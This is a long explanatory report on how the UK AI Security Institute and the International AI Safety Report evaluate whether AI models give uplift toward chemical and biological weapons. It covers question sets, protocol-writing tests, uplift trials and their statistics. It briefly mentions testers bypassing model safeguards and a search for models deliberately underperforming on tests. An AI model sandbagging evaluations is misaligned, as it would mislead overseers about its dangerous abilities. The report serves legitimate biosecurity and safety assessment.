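# How the UK AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report treat chemical and biological risk

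## What are the Institute and the Report, and what do they mean by chemical and biological risk?

The UK AI Security Institute ("the Institute") is a research organisation inside the British government that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The International AI Safety Report ("the Report") is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what such models can do, what harm could follow and how people might prevent it. Both deal with the possibility that an AI model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Both also go back to the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and they still have people in common. Because of these ties, readers who compare the two need to know how far one can serve as a check on the other.

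### The Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the Institute at the Bletchley summit. The idea grew out of a Downing Street meeting earlier that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Institute was originally called the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. Ministers presented the change as a shift towards national security risks, including chemical and biological weapons.

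The AI Security Institute is large for a body of its kind. According to its web page, it has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a financial year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, also spoke in October of "over a hundred" technical experts. In May, the New York Times reported roughly 100 employees of all kinds, so the full headcount is a little uncertain. The Institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year.

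HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists a further £120 million for the Institute and, as a separate item, £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab's stated purpose is to apply AI to the detection and surveillance of biological threats.

The Institute's place in government is less settled than its funding. It developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged with the business department in July 2026 (Civil Service World, 2026, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*). At the end of November, the Institute's website still listed DSIT as its parent department on the page containing its two directors' letter to Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

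The Institute tests models before and after their developers release them. Early access is more useful because developers can fix weaknesses before launch. When the Institute's testers get past a model's safeguards (the trained refusals and filters that stop it from giving harmful help), they tell the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, and the Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

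The arrangement has no basis in law, and the Institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the arrangement broke down when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Washington had dropped the request by 11 October, after an interruption of 17 days (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the Institute can no longer take privileged access for granted, which seems right.

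Another limit on the Institute's access is that its researchers do not learn how the leading models were built and trained, as The New York Times noted. They see only a model's responses to questions, so it is harder to judge, for example, whether the model reasoned its way to an answer or the question was in its training data.

Outsiders see only part of what the Institute finds. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* places chemical and biological risks among the most serious emerging dangers and groups the work on them under "dual-use science", meaning scientific ability that has good uses but can also help an attacker. It describes the Institute's cyber research in some detail, including the number of automated tests (more than 80), but for dual-use science it gives only a one-sentence definition and a footnote saying that the document will not cover the details. The reason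 is clear, since a full account of which questions a model answered well could itself help an attacker. But withholding these details means that the public results on chemistry and biology are mostly aggregates, and that no outsider can rerun the most sensitive tests.

### The Report

At Bletchley, 30 countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. As host, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning Canadian computer scientist, to produce a report, and he has chaired every edition. The Report covers what it calls "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, including the large language models behind chatbots.

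An Expert Advisory Panel supports the chair by giving technical feedback, but it does not endorse any policy. Its members are nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The list of nominating governments in the February 2026 edition includes China but not the United States (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). More than 30 people write the Report, and specialists in each subject read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to adopt.

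The Report makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The Report is meant to inform that choice, so it does not set a level of danger at which a government should step in.

There have been three editions and two shorter updates:

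- 17 May 2024: the Interim edition, DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, for a summit in Seoul.
- 29 January 2025: the first full edition, DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), for a summit in Paris.
- 15 October 2025: the first Key Update, on capabilities and their implications for risk. The Australian government hosts a page on it, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025).
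- 25 November 2025: the second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, with a page of its own, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).
- 3 February 2026: the second full edition, announced in PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), shortly before a summit in India.

The Key Updates exist because a yearly report turned out to be too slow, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl say in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The February 2026 edition, which appears to be the latest, now has the same problem because it is ten months old. Bengio has since co-chaired the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which released a preliminary report on 1 July (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). That report is easy to confuse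 with the series but is separate from it. The Report's writers narrowed its scope in 2026, partly to avoid overlap with the panel. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects and kept the risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, including chemical and biological weapons.

### How independent the two are of each other

The Institute helps to run the Report. A secretariat organises the reviews and supports the writers. The February 2026 edition lists nine secretariat members from the Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute with which Bengio is affiliated. The British government has promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home. The Crown owns the copyright, and enquiries go to DSIT. Bengio also sits on the Institute's advisory board.

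The writers, however, have full discretion over the content, under the chair, and DSIT stated that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the January 2025 edition. That assurance comes from the government that commissioned the work, and outsiders have little means of checking it. But reviewers nominated by dozens of governments, including several unfriendly to Britain, read the draft, which gives some protection against a slant towards one British agency's findings.

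The bigger reason for care is that the Institute and the Report may rely on the same evidence. The Institute gives models tasks and records how well they do. The Report involves no such tests. It reviews published work, including the Institute's, and assesses how much that work shows. If the Institute finds that models have improved at some laboratory skill and the Report then cites that finding, there is still only one piece of evidence. The Report adds something of its own when it draws on other experiments or evaluates whether the Institute's method is sound. So for each point on which the two agree, it is worth checking where the Report's evidence came from.

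The Institute and the Report also both depend on AI companies. The Institute relies on them for access to models, and some of the Report's evidence comes from what they have disclosed about their own tests. If a company withheld an unfavourable result, it could leave a gap in both. Because the Report synthesises existing research, it does not include findings that the Institute shares only with government agencies and developers.

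### Pathogens, toxins and chemical weapons

A pathogen is a microorganism, such as a virus or bacterium, that causes disease. A pandemic pathogen can spread from person to person across the world. Many pathogens cannot do this, including some that infect people from animals, soil or food but rarely or never pass between people. A biological weapon therefore need not be able to cause a pandemic.

A toxin is a poison made by a living organism, or a synthetic copy of such a poison. It comes from biology but behaves like a chemical because it does not multiply or spread from person to person as influenza does.

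A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps in order to kill or injure people by poisoning them, together with any device for releasing it. Industry uses many poisonous substances every day, and they count as weapons only when someone makes or keeps them for that purpose.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring microbes or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans the means of delivering them as weapons. Toxins are covered by both treaties.

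The difference that matters most for judging AI risk is contagion, because infections can multiply. Epidemiologists use a reproduction number, *R*, for the average number of people one infected person infects. Starting from a single case, and while almost nobody is immune, the *n*th round of infection produces roughly *R*ⁿ new cases. If *R* is 2, the tenth round produces about a thousand new cases and the twentieth about a million. If *R* is one half, the outbreak dies out on its own.

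A chemical or toxin has no reproduction number, because its victims don't infect other people. A gas can drift downwind, and residue on a victim's clothes can injure a rescuer, but the total quantity only shrinks after the release. The harm from a chemical attack therefore depends on how much the attacker made and delivered. The harm from a pandemic pathogen depends much less on the amount released, since a small release could in principle grow into a global outbreak. The same amount of help from an AI model could have very different consequences in the two cases, even if a test scored it identically.

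### Uplift and proxy tasks

A model that can answer hard questions about biology may not make anyone more dangerous, because the same answers may be easy to find online. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with a comparison resource, usually the internet alone. Asking volunteers to build a weapon would be irresponsible, so these trials need a proxy task, which is a harmless task that resembles a step in weapons work.

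A common classroom exercise, in which pupils give a harmless bacterium a gene that makes it glow, can illustrate uplift. It requires general laboratory skills, such as keeping equipment clean, measuring small volumes and following a protocol (step-by-step written instructions). Suppose 40 adults with no laboratory experience try it, half with the internet alone and half with the internet and a chatbot. If five of the 20 people in the first group succeed (25%) and nine of the 20 in the second do (45%), the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of 1.8.

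Even this result could be due to chance, because with groups of 20, a gap of that size appears fairly often when the chatbot makes no difference. The result can also seem larger or smaller depending on how it is stated, since a rise from 1% to 2% is both a doubling and a gain of one percentage point. Uplift also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. In its published plans on criminal misuse, the AI Security Institute uses what a person could already do with the internet or the dark web as the baseline. The same chatbot might show no uplift over a patient human tutor. The Institute also intends to have outputs graded against a rubric written by subject experts.

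Success on the proxy may overstate or understate the danger. A beginner who makes bacteria glow has completed one step under easy conditions, with the materials supplied. Someone making a weapon would have to obtain materials, work in secret and complete a long series of steps, and failure at any of them could end the attempt. But the people who try to make one may be more skilled or more patient than the volunteers, in which case the trial could understate the danger. The trial also measures the help a model is able to give, which can be much more than an attacker would get, because a chatbot that helps freely with a school experiment may have safeguards that block the dangerous equivalent.

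## What has the Institute found about AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology?

In May 2024 the Institute (UK AISI) published its first technical results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. The Institute had asked five publicly available large language models more than 600 questions about chemistry and biology, and most of the models did about as well as people with PhD-level training. The publication refers to the models by colours instead of names.

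Experts wrote the questions, and the Institute keeps them private, which makes it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data. Some questions could be answered from a textbook, while others required knowledge of particular papers or laboratory experience. Some were written as if by a beginner and contained a misconception that the model had to identify to answer well. The people who set the human standard could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question.

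One model was slightly weaker than these experts, and another gave incomplete answers more often. On advanced biology questions that called for experimental ideas, one model beat the experts. But models sometimes invented function names when writing code for laboratory robots.

The "PhD-level" standard is based on the answers of only a few people. Three experts answered each chemistry question, and two answered each question in basic biology.

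An AI model marked the answers. It accepted fewer than 1% of the answers that human markers had judged incorrect, but it was less reliable at identifying partly correct answers. The Institute measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two markers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.52 between the AI marker and humans, compared with 0.8 between humans. This level of agreement is good enough to support the broad finding that several models had reached expert level on such questions, but too low to rank models with similar scores.

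### Joint tests with the American institute

In late 2024 the Institute and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, jointly tested two models before release. They first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They then tested OpenAI's o1 for the same three kinds of ability.

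The UK and US institutes ran separate tests and published the results together. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), only the US institute produced the biology results for Claude. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the campaign group the Center for AI Policy, expresses alarm at how well Claude did when testers gave it bioinformatics tools, which are programs for analysing biological data. These exercises show that the two governments could work together, but they add little to public knowledge of what the British testers found in biology.

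### Answering questions

Most of the Institute's public findings on chemistry and biology are in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 ("the Trends Report"), which is separate from the Report that Bengio chairs. The Trends Report draws on two years of work with more than 30 AI systems, the newest of which date from October 2025. The Institute again does not name the models.

The Institute tested scientific knowledge with two sets of more than 280 questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the interpretation of software output and general knowledge. All the questions are open-ended, because a model can sometimes get a multiple-choice question right by ruling out the wrong options, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. An AI model marks the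 answers against guidance written by experts. When a new model is much stronger than its predecessors or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts typically mark 50 of its answers themselves to check that the AI marker still agrees with them.

The expert baseline (the score that human specialists get on the same test) is 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models now exceed the biology baseline by 60%. This is a relative figure:

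38% × 1.6 ≈ 61%

In biology, the best models scored 40% below the 38% baseline in 2022 and 60% above it roughly three years later. These percentages are relative to the baseline, not percentage points, so the top score rose from about 23% to about 61%. The Institute describes chemistry as quickly catching up.

The gap between 38% and 61% is wide, but the baseline has some weaknesses. The Institute defined experts as PhD holders or "equivalent professionals", such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may not have worked in a laboratory for some time. Motivation can also be a problem. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when they paid people a fee per answer plus a bonus for correct ones, some gave brief wrong answers to hard questions so that they could move on. This would lower the human score and make the models look better by comparison. The Institute tries to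 prevent this by working with people it knows well, and there is no sign that the problem distorted these baselines, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

### Writing protocols

A model that knows facts about biology may not be able to guide someone through an experiment. The best test of this is an uplift study with human volunteers, but such studies are slow and expensive. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a cheaper substitute that the Institute developed in 2024. Testers give a model a broad goal, and the model has to write a complete protocol for reaching it. Writing one would take a human expert several hours.

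An AI marker then scores the protocol from 0 to 10 using a rubric in which each level includes every requirement of the levels below. The marker stops at the first level where the protocol fails a requirement. The score is meant to reflect how likely the protocol is to work if someone follows it exactly. The Institute calls a protocol feasible if it scores 5 or above. A protocol with a lower score lacks something essential and would fail. The marker grades each protocol ten times, and the Institute reports the median.

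The researchers published one harmless example, which involved genetically engineering a garden plant. The AI marker judged 86% of the protocols from OpenAI's o1-preview to be feasible, and 61% of those from the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts then marked a small sample of the "feasible" protocols and downgraded more than 70% of them. A common fault, which the AI marker had let pass, was naming a generic component where the rubric required a specific one. The researchers themselves ask whether this omission would ruin a real experiment, and the answer is unclear. Still, the 86% is probably too high by the rubric's standard.

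Pencharz and colleagues also report that the marker cannot check facts and sometimes hallucinates content that is not in the protocol. It gives low scores to valid approaches that the rubric does not cover, so its scores can be too high or too low.

In the Trends Report, the Institute applied a version of this method to three tasks and dated the first feasible protocols to late 2024. It also had some protocols checked in a laboratory and reports that they were feasible. A laboratory check is much better evidence than an AI marker's score, but the Institute has not published how many protocols it checked, how many failed, or how skilled the people doing the work were. Their skill matters because a practised scientist can correct a flawed instruction almost without noticing, while a beginner may not be able to.

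The Institute also lists protocol writing among the tasks on which models now outperform PhD-level experts. It gives the experts' scores for its knowledge and troubleshooting tests, but for the protocol test it gives only the threshold for feasibility, so the size of the models' lead is hard to judge.

### Non-experts with AI and with the internet

The Institute also measured uplift directly by asking people without expertise to write a protocol for recreating a virus in the laboratory. Some used leading AI models, and the others used only the internet. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. A value of 1 would mean no difference, and the whole interval is well above that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

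Odds are easy to confuse with probability. The odds of success are the number of successes for each failure, or *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success. Suppose that 20% of the internet group succeeded (the Institute has not published the real figure). Their odds would be 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives the AI group odds of 1.175, which is a probability of 1.175 / 2.175, or about 54%. The AI group would then be 2.7 times as likely to succeed as the internet group, rather than 4.7 times as likely, which would mean a 94% success rate.

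How far the two measures differ depends on the starting point, as these invented figures show:

| Success rate with the internet alone | Success rate with 4.7 times the odds | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 multiplies the probability by nearly as much when success is rare, but by much less when it is common. The interval is also wide. With a starting rate of 20%, the success rate with AI could be anywhere from 41% to 66%.

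The 4.7 figure refers to written protocols, and the Institute checked only selected protocols in the laboratory. Transformer's article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* did not make this distinction clear. It reported the result as "almost five times more likely" and added that the Institute had tested this ability in a real laboratory.

The study is strong evidence that AI helps non-experts write a better plan. This result is less surprising given that a participant can succeed by passing on what the model wrote, and the Institute already knew that models could write feasible protocols. The study does not show whether the same people could have carried out the plan.

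### Troubleshooting

Experiments often fail, and Pencharz and colleagues thought that working out why was likely to be a major bottleneck. They therefore doubted that written plans could predict how much a model helps in a laboratory. The Institute's troubleshooting tests measure this skill more directly, using open-ended questions about things that commonly go wrong. Human experts scored 44% on these questions in biology and 38% in chemistry.

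A model first beat the experts in mid-2024. By the time of the Trends Report, every leading model the Institute tested could do so, and the best scored almost 90% above the baseline. In biology, that would be an absolute score of a little over 80%, compared with roughly 61% on the general biology questions.

The Institute also tests models with images, for example of laboratory equipment or of bacteria growing in a dish, together with the kind of question a novice might ask. It does this because a beginner may not know how to describe what has gone wrong but can photograph it. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the test's three tasks. Until recently the models' advice was far worse than that of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory, but in mid-2025 models outperformed the experts for the first time.

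Beyond question-and-answer tests, UK AISI has studied practical work. It reports from unpublished internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (hands-on work with biological or chemical materials) with a language model's help. It adds that participants who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

This is the Institute's most direct evidence about practical work, but also its thinnest. It has released no success rates and no figures for a comparison group, so outsiders can't tell how many novices would have succeeded without AI. Heavier users may have succeeded more often because the model's advice helped, or because persistent people ask more questions and are better at finishing experiments. The Institute said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish more of this work.

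### Biological design

The Institute got more mixed results when it tested models as agents, meaning systems that can use tools and carry out several steps on their own. The task was to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The work is done on a computer and produces a text file.

Models could find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases, even when the instructions did not name the sequences. But they struggled to complete the whole design, and made mistakes such as joining the sequences in the wrong order. The Institute still suggests that AI help might shorten the job from weeks to days. Someone who knows the subject can correct the order and still save a lot of time, but someone without that knowledge might not spot the mistake.

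### How far the scores can be trusted

The Institute warns that success in controlled tests may not carry over to the real world, where costs and delays get in the way. It also warns that its tests may underestimate what models can do. Its staff often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples), do not let it use as much computing power as possible while it works, and do not always build custom software around it. The Institute later reported, in a mid-2026 post listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*, that agents' measured abilities change when testers raise the cap on computing power.

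A model could also underperform on purpose. The Institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of this and found none, although its method might have missed a model that did not write down its intention.

The warnings about real-world use and about underestimation are compatible, because a score may understate a model's abilities and still overstate what a person could achieve by using it. Some of the tested versions also had different safeguards from the public ones, so the scores reflect what a model can do, and not necessarily what it would do for an ordinary user.

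The age of the results is a bigger limitation now than at publication. The Trends Report includes no model released after October 2025. The Institute said it aimed to publish regular editions, but its list of posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, contains no second edition and no newer chemistry or biology scores for general-purpose models. Most of the capability tests it has published in 2026 are about hacking.

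The Institute may well have continued testing without publishing the results, since its chemical and biological team shares findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). Other testers have published newer results. SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, found that a model it tested in April 2026 exceeded all its expert scores on written biology questions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's November model as highly capable but not a distinct step up in biology. The Institute's figures are therefore best read as a record of late 2025, and they probably underestimate what models can do now.

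In October 2026 the Institute published two studies of biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents can rebuild some of these tools to a substantial degree from limited information, but have limited success with a highly complex one. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (UK AISI, 2026) found that removing selected training data can make freely downloadable protein models safer, but that further training may undo this.

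## How does the Report weigh the evidence that AI makes these weapons easier to build?

The Report concludes that AI models can give detailed help with tasks relevant to chemical and biological weapons, but that nobody yet knows how much this raises the danger in practice. It held this position in both January 2025 and February 2026, although the evidence of what models can do grew much stronger in between.

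### Stages, novices and experts

The Report divides weapons development into stages and assesses what AI adds at each one. In the January 2025 edition, the stages run from planning and acquiring materials, through design, building and testing, to mass production and release. The February 2026 edition borrows a similar diagram from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The diagram marks the tasks where a general-purpose model could help and those where a biological AI tool could.

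The stages matter because an attacker has to succeed at all of them. Suppose that an attempt has four stages, with independent chances of success of 50%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The whole attempt then succeeds one time in a thousand:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If AI makes the first stage certain, the overall chance doubles, but only to 0.2%. If AI doubles the chance of success at each of the four stages, the overall chance rises sixteenfold, to 1.6%. So a test of one stage is weak evidence about the overall chance unless the difficulty of the other stages is also known. The Report gives no such figures for the stages, and it describes the step from measured abilities to estimates of risk as the main gap in the evidence.

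The Report also distinguishes help for novices from help for experts. In the January 2025 edition, a novice typically has at most a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject, and an expert has at least a PhD. AI might enable a novice to make an existing weapon, while an expert might use it to design a more harmful one or to save effort. Studies define the two groups differently or not at all, which makes their results hard to compare. The February 2026 edition still treats it as an open question which group gains more.

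### Evidence from AI companies

Some of the most important evidence comes from the companies that make the models. The Report puts an asterisk beside a reference if a for-profit AI company published it or more than half of its authors work for such companies. In the February 2026 edition, the section on biological and chemical risks cites 81 works, and 18 of them (22%) have an asterisk.

The section relies on these 18 sources more than their number suggests. They include the only uplift study it cites that found a substantial effect, and all four sources for a chart comparing the best models with human experts. The asterisk also does not mark all industry involvement, since publications by the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, do not get one. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research group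 Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that companies have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, because a worrying result brings extra safety work.

However, the Report takes its main figures on models' abilities and uplift from sources other than the Institute, so here it does more than repeat the Institute's tests.

### The January 2025 edition

When the Interim edition came out in May 2024, laboratory plans written with language models had not done significantly better in published tests than plans compiled from the internet. OpenAI's o1 model, released that September, did much better in the company's own tests. Evaluators preferred its plans for reproducing known biological threats to those of PhD experts 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4. It spotted errors in laboratory plans with 73% accuracy,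 compared with 57% before. OpenAI raised its rating of the biological risk from "low" to "medium".

A model only as good as the experts would win half of these comparisons, so 72% and 80% are clear leads. But a winning plan may still be bad, because both plans in a comparison might fail. The model also left out important safety information, such as when to wear protective equipment, and the writers warned that this could cause serious accidents.

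Despite these results, the Report called the real-world impact unclear. OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, and nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work under a model's instructions. Much of what governments and companies know about attackers and their difficulties is secret, and treaties and the risk of an accident limit what researchers can test. Someone with a good plan would still need materials, money and practical skill. But the Report also said that progress was making it harder to rule out large-scale risks from the next models.

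### The October 2025 Key Update

Nine months later, in the first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI systems could soon help people develop biological weapons, but that the evidence remained "limited and contested". Many of the studies had not gone through peer review, and no independent team had repeated them. Models also helped more at some stages of development than at others.

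The Key Update makes a firmer claim in the summary that opens its risk chapter than in the main text. The summary states that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats", but the main text's weaker claim fits the evidence better.

### The February 2026 edition

The most striking result in both the Key Update and the February 2026 edition comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. That figure is a percentile rank, not the share of questions o3 answered correctly. Ho and Berg report that virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

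The format helps to explain the low scores. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each question has four to ten statements, and a correct answer must identify all the true ones. With ten statements there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answers, and only one is right. The questions also draw on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn by working in a lab. This makes the result more relevant to laboratory work than a high score on a textbook quiz, but the model was still only answering questions.

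Uplift studies gave mixed results. For the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested participants on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used a model without the relevant safeguards did substantially better than those with the internet alone. Bengio and colleagues call this a "real-world uplift study", but Ho and Berg say it was text-based and did not test hands-on skill. Anthropic also kept the marking rubric private, and its scale is puzzling because the internet baseline was 25% and the company's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%.

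Earlier studies had found little or no effect. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of them. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, tested 45 people, and OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 undergraduates. Neither found a statistically significant improvement from using AI over the internet alone. The February 2026 edition gives these studies less weight because the samples were small, the participants may have been unrepresentative and the models are now out of date. Those are fair objections, but the Anthropic trial has weaknesses too, so the edition's description of the evidence as "mixed" seems right.

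Three developers added safeguards in 2025 without waiting for firmer evidence. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that further testing would reveal dangerous abilities. OpenAI took a "precautionary approach" with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence. Google DeepMind acted because its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had triggered an early-warning alert under the company's own safety rules. The companies took the possibility seriously, but their decisions are not further evidence that the models can help a novice build a weapon.

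### Biological AI tools

The February 2026 edition also covers biological AI tools, whose main danger may lie in what they offer to people who already have expertise. One survey it cites rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of these, 61.5% were fully open source, so anyone could download and modify them. Together the figures mean that about 14% of the top tools were both:

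0.23 × 0.615 ≈ 0.14

Another survey, of 375 tools, found that only 3% had any safeguards at all.

These surveys measure potential and access, and do not show that anyone has misused a tool. AI-generated designs often fail, so someone still has to make and test them in a laboratory. In one recent experiment, researchers used a biological AI model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, but it infects bacteria, not people. Developers are also adding chat interfaces, which could open the tools to people with less training. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much difference these interfaces make.

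### Do high scores justify precaution?

Sceptics argue that good answers and plans do not show that anyone could build a weapon. Peppin and colleagues, whom the February 2026 edition cites, made this case in 2024. They pointed out that information usually matters early in the process, and that an attacker must then obtain materials and equipment, do difficult laboratory work and release the result. They mentioned estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They knew of no study that had tested whether better information led to more success at the later stages, and called for research on the whole chain from intention to attack. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

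Ho and Berg accept much of this. They reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies and concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that amateurs could develop a weapon with a model's help. They argue that a low score on such a test is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous, because the questions leave out so much of the real work. Even so, they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding its protections, because the tests covered a fair part of the process and the danger was plausible.

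Ho and Berg also answer the sceptics' two main objections. The first is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that no chatbot can teach. Ho and Berg reply that virologists do not seem to consider manual skill much more important than the other obstacles, and that some tacit knowledge can be put into words. The second objection is that an attacker would need a well-equipped laboratory. They reply that many people already have access to one. They add that hands-on trials are so expensive that requiring one before taking any precautions may be too strict a standard.

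The sceptics can still reasonably reply that weak tests can never rule a danger out. If failing to rule out a danger is enough to justify restrictions, a company or government could restrict almost any capable model indefinitely, and would have little reason to improve the tests. Peppin and colleagues therefore want policy to support better experiments and more precise accounts of how AI could lead to physical harm, rather than mandate tests of doubtful validity.

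The two positions are closer than they look. Adding extra filters to a new model takes less evidence to justify than claiming that the model can enable a novice to make a weapon, because the filters are fairly easy to remove if later evidence is reassuring. The sceptics' assessment of 2024 models is out of date, but their point about the later stages still holds, and only laboratory experiments can settle how much it matters.

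### A laboratory trial with novices

The February 2026 edition came out while the results of an uplift study partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum were still pending. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published 15 days later, appears to report those results. The Forum was one of the paper's funders and had a seat on the advisory board, which authorised publication, but it had no authority over the study's design.

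The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the proxy. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

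The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet but no AI (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clearest gap on an individual task was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. That gap fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

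These results do not show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

After the trial had ended, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a small reduction in the success rate, no effect, or an increase to about two and a half times the rate without AI. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The best reading is probably that AI gave a modest benefit that was too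 small for the trial to confirm.

That is much less than the Institute found for written plans, where AI multiplied non-experts' odds of success by 4.7. The two studies used different tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference fits the sceptics' view that it is easier to help someone write a plan than carry it out.

The participants' experience suggests some reasons. Models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells, which conflicts with the Institute's unpublished finding that people who used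 a model more were more likely to succeed.

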